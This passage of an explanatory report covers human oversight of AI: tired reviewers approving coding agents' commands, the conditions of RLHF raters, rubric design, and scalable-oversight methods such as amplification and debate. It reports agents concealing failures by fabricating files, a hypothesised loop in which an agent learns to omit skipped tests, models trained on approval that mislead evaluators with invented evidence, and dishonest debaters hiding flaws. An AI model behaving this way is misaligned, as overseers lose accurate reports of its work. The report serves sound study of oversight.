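Open-source AI projects show a similar decline. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the median increase in code from regular contributors was 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. The rate of reviewers' comments fell to 36% of its earlier level on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. Because the rate fell in both groups, the increased volume of code is probably a large part of the cause, although some of the other changes may contain undetected AI-written code.

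*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading 15,000 lines at five seconds each takes about 21 hours.

Faults did not obviously rise when review became thinner at the company that He and colleagues studied. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and follow-up fixes stayed flat. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or human review may never have caught very much. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an older study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of code reviews failed to find bugs in changes that were later approved.

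He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain. A fault is counted only if somebody finds it. A developer in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described an AI-written fix that introduced a new problem in how people viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after accepting the change. Nobody in these studies knew how many faults the submitted code contained, so none of the studies gives the share of faults that code review catches.

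### How checking spreads through a company

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Anthropic's employees turned instead to what the company calls meta-work. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, describes this as managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic's agent sessions in six months. These figures are shares of sessions, not of employees' hours, and checking output is only one part of meta-work.

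Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for human input account for 80% of session delays. Neely points out that an agent left idle overnight counts as waiting, even though the person has gone home. Hochstein (2026) adds in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the company's report does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If keeping them busy doesn't matter, the delays are no reason to hurry reviewers.

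A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), notes that engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. This agrees with what He and colleagues found and has the same weakness, because people reverse only the mistakes they discover.

### When approvals become training data

If companies train agents on users' approvals, careless approval could also change the agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve output that is easy to approve, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and training then favours more such output, which makes users even less careful.

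Suppose an agent summarises the same work in two ways. One summary mentions that the agent skipped three tests, and the other just says that the feature is ready. A careful user asks about the tests, but a tired user hesitates over the first summary and approves the second at once. Training on the tired user's approvals rewards the agent for not mentioning the skipped tests, even if no developer intended that.

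The evidence is uneven along the loop:

- **Tired users approve more readily.** The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports this directly, with the caveat that it compares different people.
- **Developers use approvals as a signal.** Mitchell and colleagues note that developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by users' behaviour, including how often they disapprove. That does not establish that anyone trains an agent on clicks in permission requests.
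- **Training for approval changes the output.** The support comes mostly from chatbots. Users prefer models that flatter them and give high ratings to conversations that leave them with a less accurate view of reality. Other experiments found that agents sometimes concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but not that users' approvals had taught them to.
- **The new output weakens review further.** People mistake fluent writing and the presence of citations for accuracy, which makes this plausible.

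Nobody has observed the complete loop in a coding agent, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They suggest testing for it by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. The first link matters less if the training signal comes from a source other than the user, such as paid raters or another AI model.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their wider argument that overseeing agents wears people out. One is that users will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent prompts the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

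Users have adapted, largely by checking less. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. This may be a sensible use of users' time, but it does not restore human review of the agent's actions.

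Others argue that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement. But they argue that explanations and logs take up attention that users are already running out of, and can increase misplaced trust. Auto mode supports the case for better tools more strongly than they acknowledge, since it caught over six times as many dangerous commands as people did. But it did so by replacing the human reviewer, so it is little evidence that a better display would make people good at approving 200 commands a day.

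The third objection is that better-aligned models, which more reliably do what their users want, will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users may make models worse at supporting oversight.

The objection still has some force. If harmful requests fell from one in 500 to one in 5,000, the programmer in the earlier example would face ten a year instead of 100. Even if the programmer caught none of them, only ten would get through, compared with the 20 that get past a careful reviewer who stops 80 of the 100 today. Better models can therefore reduce harm even while review gets worse. But someone has to check a sample properly to establish that the rate has fallen.

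### How this differs from Ford

Unlike most of Ford's assemblers, the people who approve an agent's commands are mostly skilled programmers who could write those commands themselves. The software pauses for approval whenever the agent is about to act, so the programmer reviews one command at a time. That amount follows from how the program runs, and no manager chose it. Ford's engineers, by contrast, deliberately divided the work so that each man had a part he could finish.

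Unlike Ford's assemblers, programmers can also redesign their own job. They can give the agent smaller tasks, write better tests or turn off its approval requests. Managers still influence these choices. The company that He and colleagues studied measured success by the number of accepted pull requests, a count that did not reflect the decline in human review.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. They may not have lost any programming ability, but they had never learned how this program worked, which a reviewer needs to know to judge the next change to it.

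Employers have not clearly used agents to hire cheaper reviewers, although Babbage's principle suggests they would. At Anthropic, agents have so far shifted hiring toward experienced people. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement. However, one AI company is a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

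## Raters whose judgements train language models

AI companies pay people to judge what their chatbots write, and this job resembles factory work more closely than any other form of AI review does. A rater gets one item after another, applies guidelines written by someone else, and may have only a few minutes for each item. A bad rating does its harm later, through the answers the trained model gives to other people, since raters don't stop items as baggage screeners do.

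### How a comparison trains a model

The basic task is a comparison. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who checked and compared pairs of answers for the platform Outlier, about five hours a day. Such choices train a model in four steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater reads both and picks the better one, using written guidelines. These may cover accuracy, tone and how well the answer follows the user's instructions.
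3. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives any answer a score.
4. The company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It needs a reward model because the chatbot writes far more answers during training than people could read.

In the usual version, the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. If the gap is *d*, the chance is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of one means 73% and a gap of two means 88%.

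Careless rating does limited damage as long as the mistakes are random. Suppose careful raters choose the better answer 90% of the time. If half of them stop reading and click at random, the better answer wins 70% of the comparisons. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 0.85, but the better answer still scores higher, and the company can make up for the noise by buying more ratings.

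Mistakes that raters share are more serious than random ones. If hurried raters tend to pick whichever answer sounds more confident, the reward model will give confident answers high scores whether or not they are true, and buying more ratings of the same kind won't correct this.

### Time limits, pay and the right to skip a task

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, employs American raters who work on Google's AI products, including Gemini. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that the company had 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, after it laid off hundreds. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $20 for "super raters", who did the same kind of work but usually had a master's or doctorate. HR Grapevine (2025) later reported $28 to $32 for super raters whom GlobalLogic hired directly and $18 to $22 for those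 hired through subcontractors.

Until late 2024, the guidelines for rating Gemini's answers told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Android Authority reports that they must now rate the parts they understand and add a note about what they don't know. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that one contractor thought this would make the ratings less accurate, because difficult prompts would no longer go to people who knew more. Google replied that the contractors' ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

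A rater who knows no cardiology can still tell which of two answers about a heart condition is clearer and more polite. Unless the model's developer discounts ratings made on that basis, they will reward style over accuracy. If Google uses the ratings only to measure Gemini, not to train it, the harm is less direct, but they can still make a worse version look better.

Raters often have little time to look anything up. Documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2023 set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws, according to OSnews. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 American data workers, run by the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task thought it was often too short to do the task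 accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A union that is trying to organise such workers may hear mostly from the dissatisfied, so these percentages are probably too high for data workers in general.

The median worker in the survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week. But two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective hourly wage to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76.

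Raters also have few people to ask. In early 2025, GlobalLogic banned the use of its online channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to distribute a pay survey. Fraizer writes that the company's content moderators may not ask each other too many questions, although they must maintain 97% accuracy. If 97% of the items are harmless, a moderator can meet that target by approving everything. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions.

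Turnover among raters is high, as it was at Highland Park in 1913, but workers there quit, whereas raters usually leave because the work stops. One GlobalLogic rater told Wired that he was laid off by email in August 2025 and that the only reason he got was a "ramp-down on the project". The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whose essay is excerpted in Longreads (2026), was hired and fired on seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

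Ford had a reason to pay for reliable workers, because one absent man could hold up many others. Raters' comparisons don't depend on one another in this way. If a rater leaves, another does the task, so the company loses little.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for human approval makes a model more accurate or only more persuasive. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program.

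The researchers trained two small models that are now old. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers about the passages. They had three minutes per answer and earned twice as much for a correct judgement. Ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it.

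The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once on people's judgements of similar answers and once on general chatbot ratings. The table shows both results, along with those for the programming model:

| Training signal | Wrong judgements, before → after | Catch rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| General chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
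| Simple tests of programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | Fell by 18.3 points |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The question-answering models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

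The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or well over 3,000 words. Few people can read that in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. They were in much the same position as a rater with a three-minute deadline and no knowledge of the subject.

But the experiment does not show that hurried ratings caused the problem, because the judgements behind the first row came from people who had no time limit. The programming result is closer to a test of hurried rating, because its training signal imitated how evaluators checked programs. The researchers noticed that evaluators mostly tried a few simple inputs, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

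The size of the effect in current chatbots is also uncertain. The question-answering model was a version of Llama 2, which can normally process only about 4,000 tokens at once. Unless the researchers extended this limit, a typical passage would not have fit, which would have made it easier for the model to learn to argue well than to answer correctly.

The industry had a similar experience with larger models. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026) reports that around the start of 2025, people at AI companies began to worry that training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code works.

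### Why laboratories hired lawyers and doctors

Few other professions have a test like that, so AI companies began paying professionals to write them. Dzieza puts the total spending in the billions of dollars. Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as Mercor's customers. A competitor, Surge AI, advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals.

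By October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. The last two rates below come from recruiters, and few people get that many hours of work:

| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist rater at GlobalLogic | From $16 | Fraizer |
| Super rater, through a subcontractor | $18–22 | HR Grapevine |
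| Super rater, hired directly | $28–32 | HR Grapevine |
| Copywriter recruited for Mercor | From $45 | Dzieza |
| Attorney | $400 | PYMNTS |

Employers moved the hardest judgements to much higher-paid people, rather than to lower-paid ones as the prediction about AI review implied. This is probably because an AI company can see some of the damage from poor rating. People in the industry told Dzieza that after each batch of data, a project stops until the laboratory has seen how the batch affects the model. If the model gets no better at chemistry, the company knows that something is wrong with the chemists' data, much as Ford's foreman knew about bad piston assemblies when they came back from the engine line. Cigna got no such signal about its doctors' denials unless a patient appealed.

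This feedback works only if the laboratory has a sound way to measure improvement. A laboratory that judged the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment by how often people approved their answers would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

### How a rubric works

These experts mainly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. Careerflow, a careers company, says in its blog post *How Mercor Became a Global Talent Marketplace for AI Teams* that rubrics serve as the reward in training, so a bad one can train a model towards the wrong goal.

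Suppose a user pastes in a job contract and asks what to watch out for. An employment lawyer reads the contract and writes four criteria worth ten points. A novice or another model then applies them to two answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the contract bars the user from working for competitors for two years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says that the employer need give only a week's notice | 3 | 0 | 3 |
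| Works out the first year's pay correctly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests asking for a shorter ban | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **10** |

Each criterion is a pass/fail test, so the novice needs no legal training. But suppose Answer B adds that the user can ignore the ban because courts never enforce such clauses, which is false in many places. Answer B would still get full marks under the rubric, but the lawyer would then prefer Answer A, because a user who believed Answer B might sign the contract and be unable to work in the same field for two years.

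Rubrics can replace expertise only for the mistakes that experts foresee. The lawyer could add a criterion that deducts points for saying that courts never enforce the ban. A novice could apply it, but the lawyer would have to think of that mistake in advance. A criterion that deducts points for any false statement about the law would also cover unforeseen mistakes, but the person applying it would have to know the law.

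Training makes this worse, because a model rewarded according to a rubric is not penalized for faults the rubric omits. Careerflow adds that some companies are experimenting with model-written rubrics. These cost less, but a model may leave out of its rubric the same faults that appear in its answers.

Agreement between a rubric's scores and experts' overall judgements of the same answers may not be enough to validate the rubric, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows. Their training signal was in effect a rubric with two criteria, the two easiest tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the evaluators' correlation with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.63. Yet a model trained on this signal learned to write faulty programs that evaluators approved.

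The full set of tests, about 34 per problem, had a lower correlation with the evaluators' judgements, at 0.49. The two easy tests probably matched those judgements better because the evaluators were running much the same easy tests. A rubric's scores can match judges' ratings because both miss the same faults, so the comparison is useful only if the judges had the time and knowledge to find faults that the rubric leaves out.

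### How companies divide the experts' work

Companies are already splitting expert rating into smaller jobs. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers and found that some write rubrics, some grade those rubrics, and some use them to score answers. Others write the ideal answer, or the reasoning that leads to it, as though a chatbot were thinking aloud. On some projects, a team of consultants or bankers spends days inventing a company's emails, slides and forecasts. A second team uses these documents to devise tasks that the AI cannot do.

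Mercor also asks doctors, lawyers and consultants to break down their jobs into steps, according to Business Report's *How today’s AI trainers could be tomorrow’s displaced workers*. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 sets of AI tests and finds that they cover 924, or about 5%, of the 18,797 tasks in a standard list for 923 American occupations. The tests cover five of the seven legal occupations but only 12 of the 89 kinds of healthcare practitioner.

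These jobs are still much larger than comparing two answers, and a rubric can take several hours. But nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that as projects went on, demands grew while time limits and pay fell. One retail expert's job was to devise requests for data dashboards that the model would get wrong. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

Her work probably did not become easier. AI labs often want only tasks their models still fail, and these get harder to find as the models improve. A linguist who used to submit three or four rubrics a week was lucky to manage one by late 2025, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or language he asked about. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when Dzieza's article appeared. At Highland Park, tasks took less time partly because engineers had made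 them simpler. Mercor's experts are being sped up rather than deskilled, because they have to do harder work in less time.

Mercor tracks working time with Insightful, software that monitors everything people do on their computers. Some workers turn it off and finish their tasks unpaid, because they have seen colleagues disappear from a project after admitting they needed more time. The company's records then make it look as if people can meet the time target, which gives managers no reason to relax it.

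The retail expert turned off the monitoring software for another reason, to get help from chatbots. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request too difficult for them, then had another chatbot make the text sound more human. Data companies forbid this and say the software helps prevent it. Their employees told Dzieza that keeping out AI-written work is a constant battle.

Her case involves writing a task, but raters who are short of time could also ask a chatbot which answer is better. This could do more harm than random clicking, because raters who consult the same chatbot repeat its mistakes. If it prefers long answers, for instance, the reward model will learn to prefer them too.

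### Pay cuts without deskilling

In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to a new project at $16 an hour. Lindsay, an illustrator who worked on the first project, said the job was exactly the same.

The workers' weak bargaining position explains this cut better than Babbage's principle, which doesn't apply because the work needed as much skill as before. Mercor's workers are independent contractors, so it costs the company nothing to keep more of them waiting than it needs. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to describe their projects in any detail, which makes it hard to use their experience to get better pay elsewhere. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who do such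 work.

A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Plaintiffs in three class-action lawsuits argue that Mercor controls its workers so closely that it should treat them as employees.

### Rubric writers and Ford's toolmakers

Ford claimed that skill had moved into planning and tool building, and rubrics fit this description well. A lawyer who writes a rubric, like an engineer who designs a gauge, does the skilled work once, and other people or machines can then use the result many times. Suppose the lawyer charges $400 an hour and takes three and a half hours. The rubric costs $1,400, or $1.40 per answer if a model uses it to score 1,000 answers. Having the lawyer spend ten minutes reading each answer instead would cost about $67 per answer.

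Unlike Ford's engineers, though, the lawyer writing a rubric knows of no set of tests that guarantees a sound result, and knows less about the whole product. Mercor's managers call the customer only "the client", and workers often don't know whose model they are training or what it will be used for. A rubric for contract advice should be stricter if the users are employees with no lawyer than if they are law firms, so a lawyer who doesn't know who the users are has to guess how strict to be.

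Ford's plant went on needing its toolmakers' trade, but a rubric writer's project lasts only until the model can do the task, and the next project may need a different profession. Rubric writers learned their professions in earlier jobs, which some of them have since lost to AI. Dzieza's interviewees include a television writer whose employer began drafting episodes with ChatGPT and a tutor whose company replaced him with a chatbot. Writing rubrics does not teach anyone a profession such as law, so future experts will have to learn theirs elsewhere.

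## Experiments in splitting a hard judgement into easy ones

A rubric splits judging an answer into small checks, but it misses any fault that its writer did not foresee. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have a more ambitious plan called task decomposition. They would split a question that nobody can judge reliably into smaller questions, and keep splitting until a person, or a model trained to imitate people, can answer each one. If this works, it could make it possible to review work that is hard to evaluate.

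### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call their version of the plan iterated amplification. Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Developers could train a model to copy people's opinions of such designs, but those opinions may be far from the best. Training it on how real transit systems turned out would mean waiting ten years for each result.

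In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of a weak model, and the model then learns from the answers. With invented figures, the transit question might go like this:

1. At first the model can answer only simple questions, such as what a similar line cost in another city.
2. The person wants to know what design A would cost to build. One copy of the model reports that a similar line cost $2 billion, and another that design A's extra tunnel would cost $300 million. The person adds the two and gets $2.3 billion.
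3. The developers train the model to give the person's answer directly, so it learns to estimate construction costs in one step.
4. The person moves on to total cost, and asks copies of the improved model about construction, maintenance and disruption. The model then learns to estimate total costs.
5. Eventually the person asks which design is better. The copies report that A costs $400 million more but serves many more people who have no car. The person decides whether that is worth the money, and the model learns from this decision too.

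The model learns what counts as a good answer from how the person splits the question and weighs the replies, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Christiano and colleagues point out that the splitting can be clumsy, because it only has to help a little. If a person with ten copies of the model does slightly better than one copy alone, the model has something to learn from.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. But a fixed program split the questions, and the researchers say the tests do not show whether people can split real ones.

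### What skill the person still needs

In an extreme version of the plan, everyone sees only a fragment of the problem. A person receives a short question, sends smaller questions to other people, and combines their replies. Those people do the same, and so on. Researchers call this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It resembles Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for tiny online tasks, and seems to need no more skill than most jobs at Highland Park.

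William Saunders, who helped run one of the experiments described below, argued in 2019 that this comparison leaves out most of the skill. Thousands of workers may not reason well together, even if each is sensible and well-meaning. He described two other ways to set up the system. In one, a team of researchers writes down 100 million possible questions, and for each one the smaller questions to ask and a rule for combining the replies. A computer can then look up what to do, so the system needs no workers. In the other, the team writes a manual on how to split questions, trains workers to follow it and monitors their work. Either way, the quality of the answers depends mainly on what the team worked out beforehand.

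Ford likewise claimed that the skill in his factory had moved into planning. But the worker with the manual still needs some skill. Saunders compares the job to translating ten-word sentences from English into German. Nobody could list every such sentence, but a trained person can translate any of them, and must know German to do so. A person can also make sense of a question with a typing error, which a lookup table could not do.

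In return, the team takes on the very hard job of foreseeing most of the ways the reasoning could go wrong, because a worker who sees only a fragment can notice few of them. The plan would deskill the worker's job only if someone else could write a good enough manual.

### Tasks that split cleanly

Splitting can improve mental work. For their 2015 paper *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues paid 110 online workers to add up ten prices on a receipt, sort seven lines of text, or type out 30 seconds of speech. Each person did their task both whole and in pieces. In the split version of the sum, for example, they saw one price at a time and typed in a running total.

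People made fewer errors in all three tasks when the work was split into pieces. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of a wrong total was about 10% for the whole receipt and 5% for the split one. On average, 77% of participants said the split version was easier. Typing the running total probably helped because people no longer had to remember it.

The split tasks took longer overall. Cheng and colleagues write that splitting added about 42 seconds to the arithmetic task, although their model implies an increase of only 19 seconds from a base of 55. Transcription did not take significantly longer, apparently because people already split it themselves by pausing the recording. An employer who divides work on Babbage's principle hopes to pay less for the same result, whereas splitting the tasks here improved accuracy but took more time.

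The same person did all the pieces in order, so nothing was lost between workers. Cheng and colleagues also chose tasks that divide easily and have clear right answers, and they note that many complex tasks have no such obvious structure. Their result therefore applies to work like that of Prony's calculators. Meanwhile, the companies that pay raters have moved some of their work the other way, from quick comparisons to rubrics that can take hours.

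### Ten minutes on someone else's problem

Ought, a non-profit, studied whether people can solve hard problems in small, mostly independent pieces, an idea it called factored cognition. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment Ought ran from September to November 2018, in which programmers solved mathematical puzzles in relay. Each player had ten minutes to read the puzzle, the notes and the code so far, add something, and hand over to a player who had seen none of it.

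The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, so individuals would probably have solved far more than four in the same time. But Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison. Their players had no practice at working this way, and 15 of the puzzles got no more than five turns.

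The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one puzzle. They made good progress, but one line of the program mishandled the first digit of a number, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and a long program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. That player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no knowledge of the rest of the puzzle. But somebody had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needed such a test. Players had little time to do that in the relay, though a few used their turns to tidy the notes and list next steps.

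Other early experiments avoided this problem by giving some participants full background information. These "oracles", described in Ought (2018), also had no time limit. They answered the smaller questions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, so the other participants could spend their time on the more informative ones.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

While the relay was about solving problems, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument.

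The judges had not read the review. Some decided whether a set of quotations supported one of the smaller claims. Others assumed that all the smaller claims were true and decided whether the main claim followed. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

The 49 main claims had about four steps each, with seven or eight judgements per step. At the best setting for combining the judgements, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it caught 96% of the false claims but also rejected 58% of the true ones. The researchers chose this setting after seeing the results. At another plausible setting, the method accepted half the true claims and about a third of the false ones.

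Splitting the argument further did not clearly help. When the judges saw the main claim with quotations and no smaller claims in between, they accepted nine true claims and two false ones in the best setting.

The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The smaller claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The smaller claims did not establish the reason for the excitement, and the judges overlooked this gap. The second expert could not point out the gap because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no sentence in the review stated what was missing.

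Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that Ought examined in detail. Letting the second expert explain an objection in words might have helped, but the researchers had not tried it. Some true claims failed because a review can praise a film through the overall effect of two paragraphs, without any short quotation that shows the praise.

Ought later turned to language models. Its guide for programmers, *Factored Cognition*, recommends systems that split a task into steps people can understand, so that people can supervise the reasoning as well as the result. People who supervise the steps can still miss evidence that none of the steps mentions.

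### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition on a much larger scale at OpenAI. They wanted to train a model to summarise novels, but a person normally has to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it, so a program cut each book into about 200 sections of roughly 450 words. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book, which took four rounds for most books.

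People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two attempts by the model, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which after the first round consisted of other summaries. This let them work quickly without reading the books. Reading whole books would have made each training example over 50 times as expensive.

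For the final test, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and score summaries of it from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than people's.

The scores for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any individual step. Wu and colleagues say this is because errors accumulate, since a mistake in one round becomes part of the material for the next. A manager who looked only at the step scores would have overestimated the quality of the final product.

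Some mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only part of the chapter and summarized the request as a marriage proposal. Someone checking the summary against that passage alone might well have approved it. A checker in the next round would have seen only the summary and had no reason to doubt it.

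The summaries also lost some things without any single mistake. A clue in a detective story may look trivial until the last chapter. Love or resentment may build up through details that are each too small to include in a chapter's summary. Wu and colleagues say that many of the summaries read like lists of events.

Part of the problem was how Wu and colleagues organised the checking. They would have liked people to consult the original text whenever a summary was confusing, but decided against it because the models could read only about 1,500 words at a time and because it would have made the work harder to set up and do. Their method did, however, let a careful reviewer trace a doubtful statement in the final summary back through the earlier summaries to the passage it came from.

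Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so they don't need it split into 200 sections to summarize it. But the person judging the summary reads no faster than before, and must either read the book or rely on checks of its parts.

### How errors accumulate

Splitting a question into four parts, each part into four, and each of those into four again gives 64 small questions. If each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all 64 are right is 0.98^64, or about 27%.

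A second check that catches 80% of the errors lowers the error rate from 2% to 0.4%:

| Error rate per part | Chance that all 64 parts are right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 27% |
| 0.4% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 94% |

The last row uses the lowest error rate that See and colleagues give for factory inspectors. If mistakes share a cause, they cluster in fewer questions and leave more of them entirely right, but the second checker is then more likely to make the same mistakes.

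Stricter checking also rejects more good answers. If the second check wrongly rejects 1% of good parts, 47% of faultless answers will have at least one part rejected. Ought's rule that every step must pass has the same drawback, which helps to explain why it rejected so many true claims.

These figures assume that every split was right. Somebody had to split the original question, the four questions below it and the 16 below those, making 21 splits. Suppose each has a 2% chance of leaving out something decisive, such as the reviewer's reason for being pleased. The chance that all 21 are sound is then 65%, and the chance that both the splits and the parts are right falls from 77% to about 51%. To find a missing question, someone has to check each split against the question it came from, which requires understanding that question. Checking the 64 answers a third time would not find it.

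An error in one part does not always matter. If 40 of the 64 parts are independent reasons for a conclusion and any 30 of them would be enough, a few mistakes will do no harm. But if each part depends on the one before it, one mistake can ruin the conclusion.

### Sending the judge to the decisive part

Checking all 64 parts at five minutes each would take more than five hours. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a shortcut called debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. The model arguing against a wrong answer has a reason to find its weakest part and show it to the judge, who then needs to check only that part.

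Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large change to a company's software. One model writes the code and another acts as its critic:

1. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The critic picks out one step and says that a library, a package of ready-made code, does not do what the author assumes.
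4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the company's live system uses a version that behaves differently.

The judge now only has to look up which version the system uses, a small task with a pass/fail test. The answer may settle whether a change of several thousand lines contains a fault. In debate, a machine does the searching, which is the part of inspection that people usually do worse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that experiments with language models as both debaters and judge have shown some gains in accuracy.

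### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate fails if the critic cannot find the flaw. Beth Barnes described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it came up in experiments. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones, so that both sides may know there is a mistake but be unable to say where it is.

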